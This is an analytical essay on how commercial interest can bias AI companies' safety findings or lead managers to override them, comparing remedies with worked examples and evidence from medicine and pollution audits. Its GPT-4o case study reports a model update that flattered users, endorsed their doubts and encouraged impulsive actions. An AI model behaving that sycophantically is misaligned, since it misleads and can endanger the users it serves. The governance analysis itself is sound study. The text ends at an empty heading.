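# Remedies for biased safety findings and for overridden ones in AI companies

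## Biased findings and overridden findings: the distinction

AI companies do much of the research on the dangers of their own products and also decide whether those products are safe enough to release. Commercial interest can bias what a company's researchers report about a risk, and it can lead the company's managers to release a product despite an accurate report. Proposed remedies include outside replication of studies, boards that can stop a launch, and laws that protect whistleblowers, and they act at different stages of this process.

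The companies at issue are mostly frontier developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws define the group by computing power and sometimes by revenue. Other researchers rely heavily on what corporate labs publish. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts 1,527 papers on generative AI from these labs between 2020 and March 2025, with 119,845 citations, about 78 each. Academic groups generally published more papers, but the corporate share of citations was even larger in work on safety and reliability. Bias in corporate findings would therefore affect much of the field's evidence.

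### From a question to a release

Suppose staff at a frontier developer want to know whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. Someone first has to decide that this is worth testing, and how to test it. A team then runs a safety evaluation, a structured test of whether a model can do something dangerous or behaves badly under set conditions, and reports the result to colleagues. The company may publish some of it in a risk report, its written assessment of the dangers of its models and of how well its safeguards work. Finally, managers decide whether to release the model.

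A safety framework is a company's published statement of which risks it tests for and what it will do at given levels of danger. It is supposed to tie test results to the decision on whether to deploy a model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. According to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports on a model, judges how much risk remains and advises the leadership on whether to deploy. The leadership can approve or reject that advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. OpenAI (2026) has since published the Frontier Governance Framework, which relates these practices to California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

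Influence can enter at every step. It is hardest to see at the first, because a danger that nobody tested for produces no result. At the second step, it enters through the design of the test. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from social media. When Meta, the owner of Facebook, published research on how its platform benefits well-being, it accepted results at p < 0.1, a lenient threshold. (The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if there were really none.) Collaborations that looked for harmful effects on the 2020 US election applied stricter corrections for the number of outcomes tested. One of them found 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, so the researchers treated the effect as not significant.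 It would have counted as significant under the standard Meta used for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and a statistician could defend the stricter standard taken alone, but the two standards differ in the direction that suits the company.

The choice of what to measure can also bias a finding. Twitter, now X, studied whether fact-checks written by its users slow the spread of misleading posts, but counted engagement only after a fact-check had appeared. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that most of the sharing had already happened by then. Companies can also try several designs privately before they publicly register one, so even a preregistered study may be biased by how its design was chosen.

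Bias can also enter during reporting and publication. Scientists at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, which makes favourable results easier to publish. Managers may therefore read an accurate account of a risk while outsiders read a softer one, or none. Finally, managers may have complete and correct evidence of a risk and still release the model.

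### The two definitions

Findings capture occurs when an interested party's influence makes the reported evidence overstate or understate a risk, compared with what honest inquiry would have reported. Decision capture occurs when the evidence reaches the decision-makers intact, but commercial or other private interests lead them to act against it. Both phrases are descriptive labels, not established terms.

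Both definitions rely on comparisons that can be hard to make. A finding has to be compared with a study that nobody carried out, and a decision with what the evidence called for, which people can reasonably disagree about. Managers who accept a known risk because they think users gain more than they lose have not necessarily given in to a private interest. An override is easiest to identify when the company has stated in advance which findings require it to stop or delay. A decision to proceed despite such a finding is an override.

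The word "capture" comes from the study of government regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under and benefit from it, chiefly because it keeps competitors out. He noted that the US Civil Aeronautics Board had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese observe in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. Carpenter and Moss, in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that scholars had since come to diagnose capture far too easily, and set a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should give a refutable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and show that the industry intended the shift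 and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that the industry gained, or had a motive, is not enough. A captured regulator is a public body that an outside industry has turned from its duty, whereas biased and overridden findings arise inside a company, where the researchers, the managers and the commercial interest all belong to one organisation that exists partly to make money, and neither fault requires intent by definition.

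### How honest staff can produce both faults

Dropping the intent requirement has a drawback, since Carpenter and Moss included it partly to prevent careless accusations. The reason for dropping it is that people acting in good faith can still produce biased evidence and make bad decisions.

The argument about evidence comes from the philosophy of science. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner used the history of medicine and a formal model to show that industry funding can bias a research community "without corrupting any particular individual". This requires that researchers use different methods and that the system reward merit. Some methods happen to give results that a sponsor likes. The sponsor funds the people who already use them and otherwise leaves them alone. Those people publish more and advance further, and their methods spread. Bak-Coleman and colleagues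 expect the same process in technology research, alongside the sponsorship bias that other researchers have measured in medicine. Hiring and promotion may have the same effect inside one company that grants have across a field, though this is an inference.

The essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* makes a parallel argument about decisions. If a project has a 10% chance of catastrophe and people's estimates of it vary at random, a company that hires only those with acceptably low estimates ends up with a staff who sincerely favour going ahead. Dividing the work can have a similar effect. If seeing the danger requires three facts, and three teams that rarely talk hold one each, nobody sees it. The essay offers these mechanisms as proof that such a company could exist, without measuring how common they are. One commenter, who writes as an OpenAI employee, called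 selective hiring "very real" and said that people get promoted for work that is obviously useful to the company. The commenter doubted that separating teams explains much about who worries and who does not. This is one person's impression, but it gives some reason to put more weight on hiring and promotion than on separation between teams.

Better evidence on the division of work comes from outside AI. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff in 1986. She told Columbia Magazine, for *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the official inquiry had left her with a picture of "amoral, calculating managers". Her book went beyond that picture and identified two general causes besides schedule pressure, according to the summary in AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005).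 Knowledge was scattered among groups that didn't share it, and a culture had formed in which people minimized or explained away unwelcome test results. Vaughan called the second tendency the "normalization of deviance". It fits neither definition neatly, because explaining away a bad result both changes the finding and makes the decision easier.

### A decision: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI was unusually frank about how the release happened.

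OpenAI put each candidate update through several checks. Automated evaluations measured ability and personality. Safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly covered direct harms by malicious users. Experienced staff spent time talking to the model, which the company called a "vibe check". A/B tests compared the reactions of small groups of users who tried the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, but some of the expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Because the release process had no test for sycophancy, OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against a few testers' unease, and it decided to launch the update. A week later, after withdrawing it, the company wrote that this "was the wrong call".

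Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe the commercial setting in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. By April 2025, they report, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure for the product team. Four employees told them that users of the winning version were more likely to come back each day. Their account differs from OpenAI's on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss that problem.

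On either account this looks like decision capture. A warning reached the managers, and they released the model anyway, relying on measures closely tied to the product's commercial success. But nobody has shown that they believed the model was harmful; they may have taken users' approval as a sign that it was better. The evidence of a problem was also thin, as well as outweighed, because OpenAI had not built a sycophancy evaluation that could have quantified the concern, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The release was not an override, because OpenAI had no rule at the time that let a concern about the model's personality block a launch. It later promised one that would apply even when the concern is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.

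In its retreat, OpenAI also made a second decision that gets less attention. It went back to its late-March version, even though its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not want to lose the March version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The leadership plainly knew of the fault, although the March version was still an improvement on the one it replaced. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but they did not break the count down by version.

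### A finding: the dispute over OpenAI's economic research

The case on the other side is an allegation. Tom Cunningham, an economist on OpenAI's economic research team, left in September 2025. In a farewell message he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to a Wired report summarized in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025). At least one other team member also left. Wired's anonymous sources said that OpenAI had grown more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses, and preferred favourable results such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Job losses are not a danger that safety frameworks usually cover, but a company has similar reasons to play them down.

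Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied in an internal message that his view was "not that we shouldn't talk about" hard subjects. He argued that OpenAI is "not just a research institution, but also an actor in the world" and has to take responsibility for outcomes. OpenAI spokesperson Rob Friedlander told Wired that the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist, and that the team "conducts rigorous analysis" of benefits as well as disruptions.

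If the allegation is right, this is findings capture at the publication step. Each published paper could be sound and the collection as a whole still misleading. Friedlander's answer therefore does not fully address the allegation, because a team can grow and work rigorously while managers choose which results appear. Kwon's message arguably gives the critics some support, because it offers a reason for a company to handle its results differently from a university. But eWeek identifies no particular result that OpenAI changed or held back. OpenAI also evidently allowed publication on the subject, at least later. Its *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, partly by their risk of automation. Cunningham now works on evaluation methods at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, according to METR's *Tom Cunningham* page.

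Findings can also err toward alarm, and OpenAI's rival Anthropic faces that accusation on the same subject. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate large parts of white-collar work. eWeek also reported that David Sacks, the White House's special adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The accusation implies that a company can profit from fear if fear leads to rules that suit it. Interests other than profit could also push findings toward alarm, since activists or labour unions, as Carpenter and Moss note, may value safety more than the general public does. As reported, though, Sacks's charge concerns Anthropic's motive and does not identify an inflated result, so it is weaker than the complaint against OpenAI, which at least comes from people who worked on the research.

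## Why each fault is said to need its own remedy

Suppose a team at an AI company finds that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, and leaves the result out of its report. An outsider who repeats the test can put the result back. Suppose instead that the team reports everything and the managers release the model anyway. Repeating the test would then tell the managers something they already know. The case for separate remedies starts from this contrast, and it has four steps:

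1. The two faults occur at different stages. Findings capture distorts the evidence before it reaches the people who decide, and decision capture happens once they have it.
2. A remedy works only at the stage it touches.
3. Independent replication (a repeat or reanalysis of a study by people whom the original party neither employs nor controls) and external access (permission for outsiders to check a company's claims using its models, data, documents or staff) touch findings. Boards that can stop a launch, duties to disclose and protection for whistleblowers touch decisions.
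4. A remedy aimed at the wrong stage is therefore largely wasted.

Policy writing often claims that outsiders improve findings. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists independence as one of the distinctive strengths of third-party evaluation, because risk assessments are more trustworthy when evaluators have no commercial or contractual ties to developers. Research on regulatory capture contains a similar division. An industry can influence officials through incentives or through the information they receive, and *Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) distinguishes both from influence that changes what officials want.

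The worry about wasted remedies also has some support. Carpenter and Moss think that scholars diagnose regulatory capture too easily, and that people commonly choose the wrong remedy for it, often wanting to abolish the regulation instead of repairing it. But they were not comparing biased evidence with bad decisions, so the four steps need separate justification.

### A worked example

In this hypothetical example, 200 of a company's 1,000 new models are dangerous, so the probability of danger is 0.2. A test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. It flags 180 dangerous models, misses 20, and raises a false alarm on 80 of the 800 safe models. Releasing a dangerous model harms society by 100 units. Withholding a safe one harms it by 10, because people lose a useful product. The other two outcomes do no harm. The company's rule is to withhold every model the test flags.

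If the team reports every flag and the managers follow the rule, the company releases the 20 dangerous models that the test missed, a loss of 2,000, and withholds 80 safe ones, a loss of 800. The total is 2,800, or an expected loss of 2.8 per model. The rule is sensible given these losses, because releasing a model is better only if its chance of being dangerous is below 1 in 11, or about 9%. That chance is 69% for a flagged model and just under 3% for an unflagged one. Without the test, the best policy would be to withhold every model, since the 20% chance that a model is dangerous is above the 9% cutoff, and the expected loss would be 8 per model.

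With findings capture, the team suppresses half of its 260 flags, and a board that trusts the team approves every model that arrives without a flag. The company releases 110 dangerous models and withholds only 40 safe ones, so the loss rises to 11.4, which is higher than it would have been with no test.

Under decision capture, the team reports all 260 flags and the managers override half of them. The company again releases 110 dangerous models and withholds 40 safe ones, and the loss is again 11.4.

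An honest outside test, reported straight to the board, brings the loss under findings capture back to 2.8. It changes nothing under decision capture, because the managers receive the same 260 flags as before and override half of them. A board that enforces the rule brings the loss back to 2.8 when managers were overriding flags, but it makes no difference when the flags never reach it. The table gives the expected loss per model, assuming the board trusts the reports it receives.

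| Fault in the company | No remedy | Honest outside test | Board that enforces the rule | Both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Findings capture | 11.4 | 2.8 | 11.4 | 2.8 |
| Decision capture | 11.4 | 11.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Both | 15.7 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 2.8 |

The two faults are hard to tell apart from outside. In the example they lead to the same releases and the same harm. The company's files contain flags for some of the released models if findings were overridden, but for none of them if findings were biased. Someone who knew how the test performs could notice that the team reported 130 flags when 260 were due, but only with far more models than a company releases in practice. So even working out which remedy a company needs probably takes some access to its internal documents, or an employee willing to talk.

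If the board instead knows that the team suppresses half of all flags, it can work out that a model without a flag still has a 13% chance of being dangerous. This is above the cutoff, so the board withholds everything and loses 8. It switches to withholding everything once the team suppresses about 30% of flags. Suspicion saves 3.4 of the 8.6 that honest testing would save, but it means withholding all 800 safe models. The board can limit the damage from bad evidence, but it can't recover what the team left out.

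These results depend heavily on the assumption that suppression and overrides affect real dangers and false alarms at the same rate, as if the people responsible could not tell them apart. Managers who could identify the 80 false alarms and override only those would cut the loss to 2.0, below the loss from following the rule. A company that overrides a flag will usually say it is doing this. Under decision capture there is little reason to believe it, because by definition a private interest drives the choice. In practice, though, presumably some overrides serve a private interest and others are attempts to correct false alarms.

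### When a company has both faults

The bottom row of the table describes a company whose team suppresses half of the flags and whose managers override half of the rest, so only a quarter of the flags stop a release. The loss is 15.7. Either remedy alone reduces it by 4.3, to 11.4, and adding the other reduces it by a further 8.6, to 2.8.

A short formula shows why. Let r be the share of flags that the team reports and d the share of reported flags that managers obey. Then:

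expected loss = 20 − 17.2 × r × d

The 20 is the loss from releasing everything. The 17.2 is society's gain if the company obeys every flag (18 in avoided harm, minus 0.8 for the safe models withheld). Because r and d are multiplied together, improving one is worth more when the other is already high.

Economists call such remedies complements. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, define activities as complements if doing more of some raises the return to doing more of the others. The gain from increasing all of them together is therefore at least as large as the sum of the gains from increasing each alone. In the example, the two remedies save 12.9 together, while their separate savings add up to 8.6.

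Milgrom and Roberts used the idea to explain why companies elsewhere often got poor results when they copied single practices from Japanese firms. The same problem can arise with these remedies. Suppose each costs 5 per model and saves only 4.3 on its own, while the two together cost 10 and save 12.9. Neither is worth buying alone, but the pair is. A company or government that tried only outside testing and measured the benefit would draw the wrong conclusion about its value.

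This already weakens the claim about waste. When a company has both faults, neither remedy is aimed at the wrong stage, although each will look disappointing until the other is added. If the board is suspicious, the remedies are still complements, but only slightly. Such a board would withhold everything and save 7.7 without any outside test, so the two separate savings add up to 12.0, close to the joint saving of 12.9.

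### Whether better evidence can change a decision

The example assumes that each remedy affects only its own stage, which is the most doubtful part of the argument. Managers may find it easier to override a confidential flag from their own staff than a public one from an outside laboratory. If publishing the outside result cuts the override rate from a half to a quarter, the loss under decision capture falls from 11.4 to 7.1, so a remedy meant for findings removes half of the avoidable loss from bad decisions.

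Suppose a company bears only part of the harm it causes, and withholding any model costs it 10 in lost revenue. Releasing a flagged model causes expected harm of about 69, so the company gains from an override if it bears less than about 14% of that harm. Publishing the result can raise the company's share, because customers, insurers and courts learn that it had a warning. This depends on the result becoming public, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

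The best evidence that better findings can change conduct comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, India, plants that could pollute heavily must pay auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants. For a randomly chosen half, they assigned the auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. An independent agency rechecked a random sample of readings without warning, and in the second year the auditors' pay depended on their accuracy.

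Under the ordinary system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as below the legal limit. The new arrangement made such false reports 80% less likely. The plants then cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. The plants presumably had some idea of their own emissions all along, so they probably changed their conduct because the regulator would now find out. This counts against the strict claim that a remedy for biased findings has no effect on decisions.

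However, the regulator could also punish the plants and was already prepared to act on an honest report. It reserves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Duflo and colleagues warn that the result may not apply to other sectors. They tested the four changes as one package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of independence from that of rechecks or pay. A pollution reading is also much simpler than a judgement about whether an AI model is dangerous.

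Another experiment by the same economists points the other way, but it is weak evidence for keeping the two kinds of remedy apart. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2014) had an Indian regulator inspect a random set of plants more often. These plants were more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on them, and their average emissions did not fall significantly. This would support separate remedies if emissions stayed the same because nobody acted on the evidence. In the published version (2018), however, they attribute the weak effect to poor targeting. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the inspections the regulator chose for itself, which they estimate cause three times as much abatement. They also conclude that the regulator's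 information is poor and that better monitoring would reduce emissions.

The relevant cases in AI are hard to interpret. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers at the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found safety problems before release, and that the developers then fixed them. If the developers hadn't known about the problems, they responded as a sound decision-maker would to a new finding, which fits the original argument. A better test of the argument would be a developer that already knew about a problem and fixed it only once outsiders knew too.

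If publication does reduce overrides, the conclusion that the remedies are complements also changes. Suppose again that the outside test cuts overrides to a quarter, this time at the company with both faults. The test alone then saves 8.6, the board alone saves 4.3, and together they save 12.9, exactly the sum. If the test reduced overrides further, the remedies would become partial substitutes. They are therefore complements only to the extent that each acts mostly on its own stage.

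A remedy can also make the other fault worse. In an earlier draft of *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) found that auditors falsified most for the pollutants on which a high reading was most likely to bring a sanction. The reformed auditors were more truthful overall but showed the same tendency. This comparison between pollutants was not randomized, but the logic applies to a company too. Managers who can no longer override a flag have more reason to stop it from being raised. If a strict board takes over a company with honest tests and the managers respond by getting half of the flags suppressed, the loss returns to 11.4. If they get more than half suppressed, the loss is greater than it was before the board took over.

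*Biased Boards* (2024) describes an economic model in which a board can learn by gathering information itself or by talking to the chief executive. A friendly board communicates better with the chief executive, while an aggressive one has stronger incentives to gather its own information. A board strict enough to enforce a safety rule may therefore hear less from management and have to investigate more on its own. This seems a good argument for having outside tests in place before a company's board becomes strict, or at least at the same time.

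### Remedies that act at both stages

The third step also sorts the remedies too neatly. Disclosure is grouped with remedies for decisions because a company can't as easily break a rule quietly once it has published it, but publishing methods also lets outsiders correct findings. Bak-Coleman and colleagues could point to the lenient statistical threshold in Meta's well-being research because Meta had published the work. If disclosure restored half of the suppressed flags in the example, the loss under findings capture would fall from 11.4 to 7.1, as much as publishing an outside test achieves under decision capture.

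Disclosure is much better at exposing a bad method than a missing result. A team that leaves a flag out of its internal report will presumably leave it out of the public one. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Whistleblower protection can help here, because an employee who saw the original result can reveal that it was softened or withheld. It also helps with decisions when an employee reveals an override.

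Outsiders can also be given access to a company's decisions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine how a company decides to develop and deploy its models, using governance records and interviews with staff. They propose that the company's board and executives receive the full report even if the public version is redacted. An auditor could then tell the board that managers are ignoring the safety team. The auditor still couldn't stop a launch, and a board with the formal power to stop one may be unable to use it in practice if it depends on managers for information.

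Completely separating outsiders from the company may not be ideal either. In Tai's formal model, an industry that hopes to win over an official produces useful information in the process, so making the official immune to influence is not generally the best policy. It is better to appoint someone whom informative lobbying can persuade, but who starts out more opposed to the industry than the politicians making the appointment. A developer's staff know a great deal about its models that outsiders don't, so a sceptical evaluator in close contact with them may similarly learn more than one who stays away. Tai's model is about public officials, however, so the analogy is only suggestive.

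### Leaders who choose what to test

The claim that the faults occur at different stages also has a problem, because the company's leaders usually decide before testing starts which dangers to test for, how much time the team gets and which models it examines. Before the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so there was no score for anyone to suppress. Brundage and colleagues describe a conflict of interest inside developers that includes pressure on safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early to meet a deadline.

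When managers narrow a test for commercial reasons, the fault counts as findings capture even though managers caused it, and repeating the team's work will not fix it. Suppose the narrower test catches 90 of the 200 dangerous models instead of 180 and raises the same 80 false alarms, so the loss rises from 2.8 to 11.8. An honest outsider who repeats the narrow test gets the same result, so the loss stays at 11.8. It returns to 2.8 only if the outsider is free to ask the questions the company avoided, or if the board orders the company to ask them. The board's order is a remedy for decisions that can therefore repair a finding.

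It matters who sets the terms of an outside test. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors define their own measures instead of checking the ones a company has selected. They also warn against "portfolio blindness", where an audit covers the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. Such an audit can be accurate about the system it covers and still mislead people about the company.

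The two faults may also have a common cause. Selective hiring and promotion can leave a company with both testers and managers who are relaxed about a risk. This resembles the influence in Tai's model, which works by changing what people want. If such selection is common among AI companies, the faults will tend to occur together, and the bottom row of the table will be a better guide than the two rows above it. An investigator might also have no single suppressed result or dramatic override to find.

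### What survives of the argument

The strict version of the argument is wrong, because leaders shape the evidence they later receive, several remedies work at both stages, and a public finding can make a bad decision more damaging to the company. A narrower version is right. An outside test gives nobody the power to stop a launch, and someone who has that power may still lack a test result they need. When a remedy for one fault also helps with the other, it generally does so through something extra, such as publication, a regulator that can impose penalties, or a board that is willing to withhold everything. It makes sense to check that this extra element is present before relying on it.

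The advice to match the remedy to the fault also depends on a correct diagnosis, which outsiders often won't have. Suppose that a company has one of the two faults in the example, equally likely to be either, and that each remedy works only at its own stage. Choosing one remedy saves 4.3 on average, while choosing both saves 8.6 for certain. The second remedy is thus worth as much as the first, and more if there is a real chance that the company has both faults. On these assumptions, somebody who can't tell which fault a company has, but thinks that one remedy would be worth its cost, should also want the other if it costs the same.

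## Independent replication of safety findings

An AI company might train a model with a new method, find that the model refuses 98 of 100 requests for help with a weapon, and conclude that the method makes models safe. An outsider could check this conclusion in four ways, each suited to a different kind of bias.

| Check | What the outsider does | Bias it can catch | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
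| Rerunning the test | Repeats the same procedure on the same model | Altered results, or one lucky run picked from several | A test that was too easy |
| Reanalysing the data | Scores the company's 100 transcripts again | Altered or lenient analysis | Transcripts the company left out |
| Testing the claim elsewhere | Tries the method on another model, often with new questions | A result that depends on a favourable test design | Errors specific to the company's own model |
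| Reviewing the argument | Compares the conclusion with the reported results | Overreaching conclusions | False results |

If a company ran a test five times and published only the best run, a rerun will probably give a worse score and expose the selective reporting. But none of the four checks is likely to reveal a second test that gave a bad result and that the company never mentioned.

Reanalysis also needs complete data. Meta shared data with academics through a programme called Social Science One. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that researchers had produced several papers before anyone noticed that the data lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. There is no sign that Meta left them out on purpose, but someone reanalysing those papers from the same files would have repeated the error. During the later collaboration on the 2020 US election, Meta introduced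 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which reduced the amount of it on the platform during the study. The published work did not disclose this, so an outsider could have checked every calculation without learning that the period was unusual.

A failed replication is weak evidence of commercial bias, because replications often fail for other reasons. The National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023) reports that scientists at the drug company Bayer could replicate only 21% of the published studies they examined, and that another drug company, Amgen, found that replications confirmed the conclusions of only 11% of preclinical cancer studies. Measuring the effect of sponsorship therefore requires comparing many studies.

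### The size of sponsorship bias in medicine

Medicine has the best measurements. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues, gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Together these papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The main results were:

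| Outcome in sponsored studies, compared with others | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable result on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable result on harms | 1.37 (0.64–2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable overall conclusion | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusion agrees with the results | 0.83 (0.70–0.98) | 6 | Not stated |

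A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 60% of other studies favour a product, about 76% of sponsored studies do. The row on harms is the closest to AI safety but the least informative. Its interval is compatible with sponsored studies reporting favourable results on harms anywhere from a third less often than other studies to nearly three times as often.

Lundh and colleagues also checked whether sponsored studies had the usual weaknesses. These studies were no worse at randomizing patients, following them up or reporting all their outcomes, and were somewhat better at blinding. A reviewer who checked each study against a standard list of faults would therefore have missed the bias. It could have entered in other ways, such as through the choice of question or "spin" in the conclusions, both of which Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017)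 lists. The lower agreement between results and conclusions suggests that spin is part of the explanation, and an outsider can detect spin by reading the paper carefully.

Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases drug studies. That seems somewhat too strong given the review's quality ratings. Nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random, and companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already expect to work, which would raise their success rate without any bias.

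Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, found a far larger effect in review articles. They collected 106 reviews published between 1980 and 1995 and had two assessors rate the quality of each without knowing who wrote it. Thirty-nine reviews concluded that passive smoking is harmless, and authors with ties to the tobacco industry wrote 29 of them. After adjustment for quality, peer review, topic and year, affiliation was the only factor associated with finding no harm. The odds of that conclusion were 88.4 times higher for authors with industry ties (95% confidence interval 16.4 to 476.5).

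At most 77 of the reviews came from unaffiliated authors, so those authors found no harm at least 13% of the time. If their rate was 13%, the odds ratio of 88.4 implies a rate of about 93% for affiliated authors, which is roughly seven times as high, not 88 times. That is still a very large difference between people reviewing the same subject, and rerunning the underlying studies would probably have done little to reduce it. The comparison can't show whether tobacco money changed anyone's mind or went to people who already doubted the danger.

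Sponsorship doesn't always push results in the same direction. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pooled 49 animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs and found larger benefits in the studies that industry had not sponsored. Yet the industry-sponsored studies more often drew conclusions favouring the drug (18 of 19, compared with 21 of 28 others), although chance could explain that gap. A company deciding whether to pay for expensive human trials has good reason to want accurate animal results. An AI company may likewise want accurate tests when it uses them to fix a product, but be more tempted to soften the account it gives to outsiders.

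### Why these figures do not carry over to AI

The 27% figure from medical research does not show how biased AI companies' safety results are. Medical researchers can compare sponsored and independent trials of similar drugs, but often only an AI model's developer can run a given study. Drug companies also have a fairly clear interest in what a trial finds, while an AI company may gain from reassuring results about its own product and, if critics such as Sacks are right, from alarming results about AI in general.

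These figures could understate or overstate the bias in AI safety research. Drug companies have legal duties to report many clinical trials, so the Cochrane figures partly reflect the bias that remains under such rules, and AI research without them might be more biased. The passive smoking figure comes from an industry that was deliberately creating uncertainty and wrote in one memo that "doubt is our product", as the National Academies recount. That figure is probably a poor guide to AI companies whose staff include many people worried about the risks.

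Research on social media is a closer comparison. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in Science, Nature, PNAS and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a tie to Meta, X, Google or Microsoft recent enough to require disclosure under the journal's rules. Only 20% of the articles disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Among the 227 that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie. These figures don't measure how much the ties shift results, and nobody seems to have measured that for AI safety research either.

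### Industrial selection

Replication works best against errors that a second researcher would not repeat. It is less useful against industrial selection, the process Holman and Bruner modelled in which a sponsor's funding spreads the methods that suit the sponsor, because a second researcher would probably repeat the resulting errors.

Holman and Bruner's main example is a class of heart drugs. The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, and some researchers judged them by that measure. Drug companies supported these researchers, many of whom became leaders in the field. A large trial that counted deaths later found that some of the drugs were killing patients. Before that trial, laboratories could have repeatedly replicated the finding that the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats without discovering that some of them were deadly.

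A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose half the researchers in a field use a method that finds a product safe in 90% of studies, and half use a second method that finds it safe in 40%. At first, 65% of studies find the product safe. A sponsor then pays for users of the first method to publish twice as much as they otherwise would, and each new generation of researchers adopts methods in proportion to the previous generation's publications. The ratio of first-method to second-method studies is 2 to 1 in the first generation, 4 to 1 in the second and 8 to 1 in the third. By then 84% of studies find the product safe, although nobody has altered a result. If someone repeats a favourable first-method study, they will confirm it 90% of the time using the same method, but only 40% of the time using the second.

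Replication is useful in this case if it changes the method, and researchers the sponsor didn't fund are the most likely to attempt that. Choosing replicators by their standing in the field makes such researchers harder to find. In their study of social media papers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that authors with six or more papers in the journals studied almost always had industry ties. The 10% of authors with the most industry support accounted for 79% of all such support, measured in years of funding or collaboration.

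Some of the conditions for industrial selection exist in AI. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, large technology companies funded about 10% of the papers, counting only acknowledged funding. Of the industry-funded papers, 12% were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none. Industry-funded papers also cited one another slightly more than expected. But good researchers may attract both money and citations. Public or nonprofit bodies also funded about half of all the papers, so many researchers without company funding remain. Nobody has shown that industrial selection has biased the methods of AI safety research.

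### Questions that nobody studies

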